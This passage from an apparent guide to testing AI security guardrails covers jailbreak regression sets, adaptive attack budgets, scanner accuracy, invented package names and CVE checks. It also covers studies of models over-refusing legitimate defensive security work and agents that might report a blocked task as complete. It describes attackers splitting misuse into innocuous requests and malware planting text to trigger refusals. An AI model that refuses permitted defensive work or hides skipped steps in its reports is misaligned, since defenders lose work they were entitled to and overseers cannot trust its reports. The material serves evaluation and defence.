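After the campaign, testers can save each exchange that was a confirmed miss, along with its label and the versions of the guardrail and policy, and run it again after every update. This is a regression test, which checks that a known fault hasn't come back. OpenAI describes its confirmed misses as a test set of this kind. The set also needs harmless requests on the same subjects, because a developer can fix any miss by blocking the whole topic.

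Developers also want to train the guardrail on the attacks it missed. A guardrail will usually catch an attack it has trained on, so they can hold some misses back for testing. If OpenAI trained on 88 of its 132 misses and the new monitor caught the other 44, its miss rate on similar items could still be as high as about 7%. Each red-teamer's reports should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, since one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

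A fixed set of old attacks overstates robustness, however carefully developers split it, because an attacker will not keep using the ones that fail. When OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards, it reran previously reported security jailbreaks, and none led to a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Systematic variations of known attacks also failed, but a search for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. Similarly, 30 public jailbreaks failed against Fable 5's launch safeguards, but the UK institute's team got answers to single questions within a few hours.

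Fixed sets of prompts can also exaggerate progress. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures count refusals by the model itself, not blocks by a guardrail. Attacker models had written the prompts in the Astra system card's fixed set to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those earlier models to score lower. If the 59% comes from prompts of that kind, part of the gap reflects how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than the attackers it trained against.

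OpenAI also runs a harder test in which attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers. It reports results by attack budget, the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Scores fall quickly as the budget grows. A defence that stops 99% of independent attempts will stop all of them 90% of the time when there are ten, but only 13% of the time when there are 200.

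## How do you test a checker for wrong answers?

Red-teamers look for answers that would help an attacker, but a security assistant can also harm its own users by being wrong. It may write insecure code, recommend a software package that doesn't exist, cite the wrong vulnerability number, write a detection rule that never fires, or dismiss a real break-in as a false alarm. To test whether a checker catches these mistakes, testers need answers already marked right or wrong. These marks, called the ground truth, have to come from a source more reliable than the checker, and every available source has gaps.

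| Error | What can serve as ground truth | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Security tests or attacks run against the program, or expert review | Tests cover only the flaws their writers thought of, and experts disagree |
| Invented package | The public registry for the language, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript | Names come and go, and an attacker may own a name that exists |
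| Wrong or invented vulnerability number | The CVE catalogue, or the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) built on it | Some numbers have no published details yet, and lists of affected products can be incomplete |
| Faulty detection rule | Replayed logs with labelled attacks | The logs contain only attacks that somebody noticed and recorded |
| Wrong verdict on an alert | A later investigation, or analysts who judge the alert independently | Many alerts never get a second look |

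### How reviewers score a code scanner

A code scanner reads a program without running it. Reviewers measure the scanner's precision and recall by marking a sample of programs secure or insecure and comparing their marks with the scanner's flags. The sample has to include programs that the scanner let through.

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) tested the Insecure Code Detector, the scanner in Meta's first CyberSecEval. The detector had about 189 rules for 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The team labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand, 400 in all. They found that 96% of the pieces the detector flagged were insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure pieces (its recall). If a third of the pieces were insecure, the margin of error on recall is about 7 points overall but about 19 points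 for any one language.

The way the team chose the 400 pieces is a bigger problem. The team ran the detector on open-source code, took the places it flagged, and asked models to write similar code. Every test started from a flaw that the detector already had a rule for. Other flaws would turn up only by chance, so the detector's recall on insecure code in general is probably well below 79%.

Meta later built a guardrail called CodeShield on the detector (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a set of guardrails for agents that Meta uses in production. Meta's *CodeShield* documentation describes two stages. The first takes under 100 milliseconds and settles about 90% of inputs. The second examines the inputs that the first flags as suspicious, which takes about 300 milliseconds more. As with OpenAI's two-tier monitor,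 the second stage can't catch anything that the first misses.

*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide for developers, gives CodeShield a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. These figures match the detector's from 2023 exactly, so they probably come from the same measurement rather than a new test. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran CodeShield and two other scanners on new C and C++ code from ten models. It reports that CodeShield identified three unique types of weakness in the ordinary code and two in code from an assistant set up to write securely. These counts don't measure recall, because they leave out any weaknesses that all three scanners missed.

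Researchers also use the detector to grade models. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) counts code as secure if the detector finds nothing wrong with it, and cites the detector's 96% precision. But precision is the share of flagged code that is actually insecure, so it doesn't show how much insecure code the detector misses. If a third of the samples are insecure, a detector with 79% recall misses about a fifth of the insecure ones, and these make up roughly 10% of the code counted as secure.

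Hand reviews of other scanners give much lower figures. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each program came from a task designed to provoke a particular weakness, and 39% of the programs contained the weakness being tested for.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
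| CodeQL | 67% | 34% |
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% |
| Both flag the program | 76% | 30% |

Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs, almost exactly the share that was vulnerable. But its precision and recall imply that about 210 of those flags were wrong and that it missed about 195 vulnerable programs. These errors nearly cancelled out in the totals, so a tester who compared only the totals would have thought the scanner was close to perfect.

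The reviewers checked each program only for its task's target weakness, so a program they marked secure may have other flaws. If a scanner correctly flags one of those flaws, the test could count that as a false block. This narrow focus did make the labels consistent, with a kappa of 0.94 on the 108 programs that two reviewers both checked.

Scanners do even worse on code fragments, which are often all a chat assistant produces. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) tested static analysis on partial code. For one common memory error, the analysis caught only 1.4% of the real cases, though every flag it raised was correct.

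### Running the code

Testers can also attack the finished program and see whether the attack works. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared the flags of two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, with three kinds of ground truth, using only working Python programs from three models. The table gives the range across models. The BaxBench row leaves out one model that produced only 12 working programs on that test set.

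| Test set | What decides that a program is insecure | Share insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | It fails a security test | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| BaxBench | An attack on the running application succeeds | 41–61% | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| RiskyPy | A model judge finds an exploitable flaw | 46–58% | 80–94% | 48–61% |

Recall ranges from 4% to 94% mainly because of how the test sets were made. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which one of these scanners had flagged a model's solution, which favours the scanners just as Meta's method favoured its detector. SecEvalPlus includes many flaws that have no recognisable pattern in the code.

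The high recall on RiskyPy also means little, because the scanners flagged nearly every program. They flagged 94% of the DeepSeek model's insecure programs and, by calculation, 86% of its secure ones. A flag gives the operator little information unless precision is well above the share of programs that are insecure, and in most of these results it is only slightly above that share or below it.

A security test that runs the code also needs to check that the application works, because attacks can't succeed against an application that doesn't start. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this as a risk. When Lunghi and colleagues passed such alerts to the models during code writing, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. With one repair method, no attack succeeded against the applications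 of two of the models, but none of those applications worked.

A scanner also shouldn't be used to grade repairs that its own alerts prompted. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between models that received scanner alerts and models that didn't. The share of working programs that triggered no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

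That judge was a language model, so the team checked it against two software engineering experts who each labelled the same 50 programs. The experts agreed with each other on 33 of them (66%, a kappa of 0.36). One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. The judge agreed with each expert on 72% to 74% of the programs, which is more often than the experts agreed with each other but doesn't show that the judge is right. The experts had to decide whether a program had any exploitable flaw, which is much harder than deciding whether it has one named weakness.

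### Packages that do not exist

Programs usually depend on packages, ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a model invented and waits for developers to install the attacker's code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often this could happen in *We Have a Package for You!*. They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models and checked the package names against lists of every name on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not on the lists. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones averaged 21.7%.

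They also tested four of the models as checkers, by giving each a name and asking whether it was a valid Python package.

| Model | Its own names: precision, recall | Other models' names: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89%, 89% | 91%, 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82%, 82% | 78%, 78% |
| DeepSeek | 81%, 78% | 80%, 80% |
| CodeLlama | 66%, 60% | 72%, 66% |

Spracklen and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some implicit understanding of their own errors. But the models did about as well on package names generated by other models, and GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama did slightly better, so a general memory of which packages exist could explain the result. The precision figures also depend on the share of names that are invented. If half the names in the test were invented, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly rejected about 11% of real ones. At that rate, only about 23% of its flags would be correct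 in its own code, where 3.59% of names were invented.

Recognising invented package names did little to remove them. When DeepSeek had to check its packages and try again, up to five times, its rate of invented names fell only from 16.1% to 13.0%. CodeLlama's fell from 26.3% to 25.5%. Models often repeat the same invented name. In a separate test, 43% of invented names came back in all ten repeats of a prompt. If a flag triggers a retry, testers should measure the errors left after the retry as well as the checker's recall.

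Looking each name up in the registry is far more accurate, but the lookup needs care. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Churilov's earlier versions had given rates about a quarter higher. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 1,394 to 1,098 after these corrections:

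- 189 were correct code, in which a program loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it.
- 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model wrote the code but were missing from Churilov's old list.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept.
- 12 were uncertain cases or spelling variants.

A checker can also mistake modules that come with Python for invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that this mistake inflates the measured rate of invented packages by about 3 to 9 percentage points. A checker with any of these faults would block correct code.

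For the corrected figures, Churilov called a name absent only if two separate lookups both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with when the model produced its name. The date matters because 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months. A checker that looked them up afterwards would pass them, and at least one had carried malware.

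Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to catch such names by adding a classifier that uses details about a package, such as how many people maintain it. Their detector flagged 179 names, and 90 of them were on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have let those through. Raj and Sahu conclude that the classifier and the existence check cover different threats. They may be right, but 36 of those 90 flags were for "pil", and PIL is the correct name for importing the well-known Pillow package. The flags aren't labelled, so nobody can tell how many were correct and how many were false blocks.

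### A real number attached to the wrong product

A vulnerability check can fail the same way a package check can, by confirming that something exists but not that it fits the question. Suppose the hospital analyst asks why staff can't log in to the mail server. The assistant blames CVE-2016-3722 and advises her to update the server. That number is real, but it refers to a flaw in Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, that let some users trigger a login failure.

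| What the checker compares with the record | What the record holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The number only | The number exists | Passes the wrong answer |
| The number and the product | The product is Jenkins, not a mail server | Flags it |

The analyst would lose time updating the wrong machine, and the real cause would remain. A product check also misses answers that name the right product but the wrong version. This flaw affects Jenkins before version 2.3, so an answer that blames it for trouble on version 2.4 is wrong too.

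Stricter matching creates false blocks. GitHub's advisory lists the affected product as "org.jenkins-ci.main:jenkins-core", so a checker that requires identical text would reject a correct answer about "Jenkins". An advisory may also not list every product from other companies that contains the affected software, so the checker could reject correct answers about those products. The existence check may reject a genuine CVE number that has no record yet, because organisations reserve numbers before publishing the details.

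Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, provide data for estimating how much an existence check would miss. They asked ChatGPT to describe the vulnerabilities for 100 real CVE numbers and 100 fake ones, after confirming that the fake numbers were not in the NVD. A reviewer found 96% of the descriptions for real numbers believable, and 97% of those for fake numbers. When asked whether the fake numbers were real, ChatGPT identified none of them as fake. For the real numbers, 95 of the 100 descriptions had nothing to do with the true advisory.

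An existence check would have flagged all 100 answers about fake numbers and none of the 95 unrelated descriptions of real ones, for a recall of 100 out of 195, or 51%. On a test set with only fake numbers, its recall would have been 100%. A single person graded the descriptions. Newer models that look up the record before answering may do much better, but an existence check would still miss any wrong description of a real number, whichever model wrote it.

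Testers can make more wrong answers by swapping CVE numbers between correct ones. A swap between a Jenkins flaw and a mail server flaw is easy to catch, so the test set also needs swaps within the same product, where only the version or the type of flaw differs.

### When a model judges correctness

Model judges can assess an answer in context, which a lookup can't, but they can draw only on the text they are given and their training. Burton, Shala and Das tested this at Trend Micro in *LLM as a Judge*. They found that judges work well when the answer itself contains the evidence, as when deciding whether a piece of code is malicious. Trend Micro is a security company that sells guardrails, and the article also promotes the company's own judge model.

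Invented packages were harder to catch. In one case, a model told the user to install "mlj" as a Python package. MLJ is real machine-learning software, but it is for Julia. GPT-4, acting as the judge, missed the error. After several such misses in Python and Go, the team used a model only to extract the package names, then looked up each one in a registry. They acknowledge that this still can't identify a real package that is malicious.

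The team then compared several models' judgments with human labels on more than 800 responses. Most of the models had similar accuracy, and the team chose Trend Micro's own model for its balance of accuracy and cost. The scores combine several kinds of attack, including leaks of hidden instructions, so they don't show what share of invented packages each model catches. Because Trend Micro sells one of the models, a buyer would want the same comparison from an independent group.

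A judge from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Churilov found 104 nonexistent package names that all five models generated, although the models came from four companies. A judge that has learned the same false name is likely to approve it.

The answer under review can also bias the judge. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), which describes a system for finding flaws in AI software, warns of this risk when a judge reviews a vulnerability report. The system instead has a coding agent write a small demonstration of the flaw and run it in an isolated environment. A successful run is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but a failed run is weaker evidence against it because the agent may have built the demonstration badly. The system therefore leaves unresolved conditions open in its report.

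### Threat reports, alerts and detection rules

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, and models help analysts extract it from long reports. Several benchmarks measure how accurately they do so:

- CTIBench has models match vulnerabilities to types of weakness, predict severity scores, extract attack techniques and name the group behind an attack. As *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) explains, a successor called AthenaBench keeps drawing new questions from live databases, so that its answers don't go out of date.
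- *CyberSOCEval* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports. The malware questions use records of what real malicious programs did in an isolated test environment.
- *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) covers sorting threat reports, searching for more information and drafting a summary, with answers from security researchers.

These benchmarks all test the model that writes the answers. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, its score doesn't show how many of the wrong answers a checker would catch.

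Few studies in this area test checkers. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls verification the most underexplored stage of the work. Only one of the papers it covers directly measures invented content in a system built for intelligence from public sources, and none proposes a complete way to verify the results. Expert judgment is also an imperfect reference for testing a checker. In a small experiment the survey describes, professional threat hunters judged most of the fake reports they saw to be true.

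Testers can turn an accuracy benchmark into a test of a checker by saving the model's answers, marking them with the benchmark's answer key, and running the checker on them without the key. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the checker flags 150 of the 300 wrong answers and 70 of the 700 right ones. Its recall is 50% and its false positive rate is 10%. If the flagged answers are withheld, the analyst sees 780 answers, of which 19% are wrong instead of 30%. These figures apply to that model's mistakes. A better model will make fewer, but they may be harder to catch.

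Testers also have to decide how to treat partly correct answers. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that CyberSOCEval scores each answer by exact match and by Jaccard score, which is the number of choices in both the model's answer and the correct answer divided by the number in either. If the correct choices are A and C and the model picks A, B and C, it gets no credit under exact match but a Jaccard score of 2/3. A checker that flags this answer is right under exact match but arguably too strict under the Jaccard score.

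Alerts rarely come with a known correct verdict, so testers have to get one another way. They can have analysts judge a sample of old alerts without seeing the model's verdict, and include alerts that a later investigation settled. This is safer than using the verdict an analyst recorded when closing the alert, because an analyst who had already read the model's verdict may have just agreed with it. The checker would then look wrong whenever it caught a mistake that both had made.

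For detection rules, which tell monitoring software when to raise an alert, a checker can replay old logs and test whether the rule fires on the recorded attacks and not on other activity. To test that checker, testers can take 50 working rules, break each one, for instance by changing a field name in the rule so that it never fires, and count how many the checker rejects. Deliberate faults may be easier to spot than a model's own, so the test should also include faulty rules that a model wrote. The test should use logs from different attacks than the ones the checker replays. Otherwise, a rule that recognises only the checker's recordings will pass both the checker and the test.

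## What changes when a guardrail meets live security work?

During a break-in, a security team can't choose what it has to send to its assistant the way testers choose what goes into a test set. The material may include attackers' commands and thousands of lines of logs, and every false block delays the team while the intruder is still inside. How often false blocks happen in live work is hard to establish. The closest thing to a measurement comes from a student competition, and it counts refusals by models instead of blocks by guardrails.

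### 2,390 prompts from student defenders

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026) examines 2,390 of the students' prompts and the responses from three models. It counts 291 refusals, or 12.2%. The rate varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share refused |
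|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The total of 291 implies one counted response per prompt, so the three models may have received different prompts. That could explain part of the difference in their refusal rates.

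The task rates are uncertain because the study doesn't say how many prompts each task had. A rate of 43.8% could mean 70 refusals out of 160, or 7 out of 16. With only 16 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

The researchers detected refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases, including "potentially malicious", which might well appear in a helpful answer about malware. To check the method, three people read 200 responses and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the search flagged 50%. The two methods gave the same result for 80% of the responses. The search therefore flagged about 35 ordinary answers by mistake and missed about 5 real refusals, for a precision of 65% and a recall of 93%.

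The overall refusal rate may not be an upper bound, although the researchers conclude that their refusal rates are. The patterns flagged only 12.2% of all responses but half of those in the researchers' sample, so the sample was probably not a simple random one. If the researchers drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, about 65% of the flagged ones and 5% of the unflagged ones were refusals. The corrected overall rate would then be 0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5%, or about 12%, which is close to the original rate. The rate for malware analysis is more doubtful, since the phrase "potentially malicious" would appear there most often.

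### Did the wording cause the refusals?

Prompts with any of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The two groups contain different prompts, although the researchers describe them as equivalent in meaning, and a request that mentions a payload may also ask for something riskier.

Attack terms can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and that those prompts drew about 36 of the 291 refusals. Predicting refusals from attack terms and statements of authorisation alone gave an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than chance. Using embeddings of the whole prompt raised it to 0.827.

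Prompts in which students said they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition, had a refusal rate of 21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. This comparison has the same weakness, because students may have been more likely to mention permission when a request sounded dangerous. A stronger test used a model to rewrite the prompts, removing the statement of permission but keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, and differences between tasks can't explain the drop because the tasks were the same.

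Chance could still explain some of the drop, which amounts to roughly ten prompts. The researchers seem to have rewritten only prompts that the models had refused. If so, the refusal rate could only fall, because no answered prompt was tried again. Models don't always respond to a prompt in the same way, so they would probably have answered some of the refused prompts on a second try without rewording. Resending the original prompts would have shown how many. The researchers also describe rewording refused prompts to remove the attack terms, but they don't report the resulting refusal rate.

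It also reports a refusal rate of 50%, the highest in the study, for prompts that contained both an attack term and a statement of permission. That works out to about 5 out of 10 prompts.

Even if stating permission does cause refusals, a model may be right to treat such statements with suspicion. Attackers can claim permission too, and if they do it more often than defenders, the claim is evidence of risk. The study can't settle this because all of its prompts came from defenders. For the same reason, a model that never refused anyone, including attackers, would score a perfect 0% on this test.

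### Blocked in the middle of an incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days.

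Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". The company, which has a commercial interest in open models, is more measured in its written account. It advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

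In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the case to argue that guardrails slow down defenders while attackers choose models without them. Bianco notes that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business, and that most organisations could not.

Individual users describe similar trouble with ordinary work. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security group, complained in June that Fable rejected tasks as harmless as reading a blog post. In November, a developer asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work, and he finished with an open-weight model. KIberblick's *Claudes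 Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on one's own systems.

These reports show that false blocks happen in real work, but not how often. People who get their answers rarely write about it, and none of the reports gives the number of requests that went through. Some also don't make clear whether a guardrail blocked the request or the model refused it.

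### Adding more models

Security companies have responded by making their products less dependent on any one model. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The alliance proposes keeping security data and controls separate from the models, so that a product can switch models when one refuses a task. When a team at ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a known Windows flaw, many models refused.

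Sending a refused request to another model reduces false blocks but also lets more harmful requests through. Suppose three models each refuse 10% of acceptable requests and 90% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. A product that tries each model in turn blocks a request only if all three refuse it, which happens for 0.1% of acceptable requests and 73% of harmful ones. Harmful requests can reach even a trusted team's product, for example through a stolen account, so an operator who adds models has to test the whole chain on both harmful and harmless requests.

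### What the developers offer instead

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. As remedies, Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered fewer restrictions for verified defenders and narrower classifiers for everyone.

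Vetted customers in OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completes far more advanced security requests than the standard model. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of such requests, it completed 95%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Only those vetted customers have access to the Cyber model. The two models were also trained differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the guardrail's effect. It also doesn't show how many of the standard model's failures were mistakes, because OpenAI wants to keep much of this work away from unverified users.

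Verified access has its own drawbacks. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) reports that users in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A programme also can't help a team in an emergency unless the team has already joined.

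Some users may not expect to need verification, because Anthropic tells customers that everyday secure development doesn't require it. The developer in KIberblick's account was only checking his own code, but his request may have fallen within the safety margin, meaning the harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

Narrower classifiers help people who never apply to the verification programme. The most recent example is the fall in cybersecurity blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic also limits access by product. Pogorelec reported that enterprise customers outside the programme can use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. A tool with one purpose gives an attacker less freedom than an open chat, so it may need less filtering. Anthropic still calls it "a major challenge" to make safeguards both strong and precise enough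 for cybersecurity.

### Live requests look different

The models in the competition study refused none of the log analysis prompts, but guardrails blocked log analysis at Hugging Face. The models and safeguards were different, and so was the material submitted to them. A student asking how to search a log types a short question, while Hugging Face had to submit the attacker's actual commands.

A change of format alone can make a guardrail miss most attacks. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports Mozilla.ai's tests of detectors for planted instructions. One detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables, and its F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.03. Another, PIGuard, caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables. A buyer who saw only the email results would have rated the two about equal. These detectors look for planted instructions rather than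 misuse, but a misuse guardrail tested on typed questions could fail in the same way on logs.

A guardrail can also block part of a large job. Suppose a team sends 17,000 log entries in 170 batches of 100, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of the batches. The analysis would be missing eight or nine batches, probably the ones with the clearest signs of attack, so the team could lose much more than 5% of the information it needs.

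Malware authors have also planted text meant to make analysis models refuse, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026).

### Misuse in small pieces

An attacker can split a project into many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't argue for 30 days in particular. A project that lasts longer than any fixed retention period can still be missed.

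A test that scores requests one at a time can't detect harm spread across many of them. If the policy allows each of an attacker's 200 requests, a guardrail that lets them all through makes no errors according to the labels, and its recall doesn't change. Testers would need to label whole accounts or projects, including some in which the harm appears only when someone reads the requests together.

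A classifier that is nearly useless on single requests can still identify attackers when its flags are added up for each account. Suppose it flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 5% of an attacker's. Over 200 requests, it would flag about 2 for the ordinary user and 10 for the attacker. If the flags are independent, a rule that reports any account with six or more would catch 94% of such attackers and wrongly report 1.6% of ordinary users.

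That rule has two problems in security work. First, if one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, only about 5% of the reported accounts will belong to attackers. Second, the rule can't distinguish an attacker from a malware analyst whose legitimate requests also trigger flags 5% of the time. To tell them apart, the operator needs other evidence, such as a verified identity or knowledge of what the analyst was working on that week.

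Anthropic's new system for business customers leaves that judgement to people who may have such knowledge. Automated software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and the customer's own staff review the flags. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). The customer keeps control of its data but, as Help Net Security observes, also has to provide the staff to review alerts. At a precision of 5%, most of that work would be clearing innocent accounts.

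### When an agent gets blocked

When a guardrail blocks a person's request, they can ask a colleague or do the work by hand. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that an agent can't do either and might fail silently, reporting a task as complete after skipping a step. The paper argues this from how agents work and does not measure it.

Some current tools handle blocks better than the warning suggests. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes using a coding tool in September when Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped a response mid-session. The tool retried once, then handed the work to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice explaining why, so the failure was visible and partly remedied. Developers who build their own agents have to set up this fallback themselves, and Anthropic recommends doing so for cybersecurity blocks.

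A silent failure is dangerous in security because it can look like a clean result. Suppose the hospital in the earlier examples has an agent check 40 laptops for the password-stealing program. The guardrail blocks the analysis on three laptops, and the agent reports finding the program on two others. If the report doesn't mention the three blocks, the analyst will assume that the other 38 laptops are clean.

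Testers can look for this fault by simulating blocks. They run the agent on a task with a known result and replace the model's response at one step with the message a block would produce. They repeat this for every step and record whether the agent retries, switches models, asks a person or carries on as if nothing had happened. The useful figure is the share of blocks mentioned in the final report. This test needs no harmful prompts, and it works even if the operator can't inspect the provider's guardrail.

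### Same model name, different guardrail

A provider can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without changing the model's name. Providers announce some of these changes. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, so a false block rate measured in June no longer applied. Providers may not announce smaller adjustments, and an operator may first notice one when the filter blocks work it allowed the week before. Anthropic tells users that it keeps refining the safeguards on its Opus models, and OpenAI wrote in early 2026 that it was still calibrating its policies and classifiers.

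To detect such changes, an operator can send the same set of harmless requests every week and compare the verdicts one by one. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, the guardrail blocks 12 that it allowed last week and allows 2 that it blocked. If the guardrail had not changed and verdicts were equally likely to flip in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

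Operators should also run the set twice on the same day, because some guardrails give different verdicts on the same input even when nothing has been updated. Mozilla.ai ran a guard model called FlowJudge three times on the same 13,054 tool calls to see whether it could spot faulty ones. Agreement between runs was poor, with a kappa of only 0.26 or 0.27, so the model was getting different items wrong each time. An operator who tracked only F1 would not have noticed, because it was 0.5 in every run.

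### Measuring while the system runs

The best way to start is for a team to replay its own records through the guardrail. The competition study did this with the students' prompts, and a hospital could do it with a year of closed incidents, including the original files and logs. If the guardrail blocks 48 of 600 old requests, the false block rate is 8%, give or take about 2 points. The team can also see which tasks are blocked most often. But real incident records may contain passwords and patients' data, so replaying them through an outside provider is itself a risk. Hugging Face said one advantage of its in-house model was that no attacker data or credentials left the company.

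Bianco recommends monitoring how often models refuse. The number of blocks includes both correct and false blocks, so it is a poor measure of false blocks in a public product. It works much better inside a trusted team, where few requests are unsafe. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the guardrail blocks 5% of all requests, at most 2% of the blocks can be correct, so the block rate is almost the same as the false block rate. The count has to include requests that a weaker model answered instead.

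An operator who wants to try a new guardrail can first run it in shadow mode, where it records a verdict on every live request but blocks nothing. OpenAI's monitor worked in much this way for many customers from March 2026. Shadow mode has two advantages over counting real blocks:

- Users behave normally. After a real block they may reword the request, switch tools or give up, which changes the rest of the record.
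- Reviewers can read the answer that the guardrail would have stopped, and two versions of a guardrail can judge exactly the same traffic.

The new guardrail blocks nothing during a shadow-mode trial, so the old one should stay on. Customers can't run a provider's built-in classifier in shadow mode, because only the provider can stop it from blocking.

None of this finds many misses. For that, somebody has to review answers that the guardrail let through. A random sample contains very few unsafe ones, so reviewers can concentrate on answers that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a guardrail reads a million answers and makes 700 catches. Reviewers then check two groups of unflagged answers:

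| Unflagged answers | Number | Reviewed | Unsafe answers found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | About 200 |
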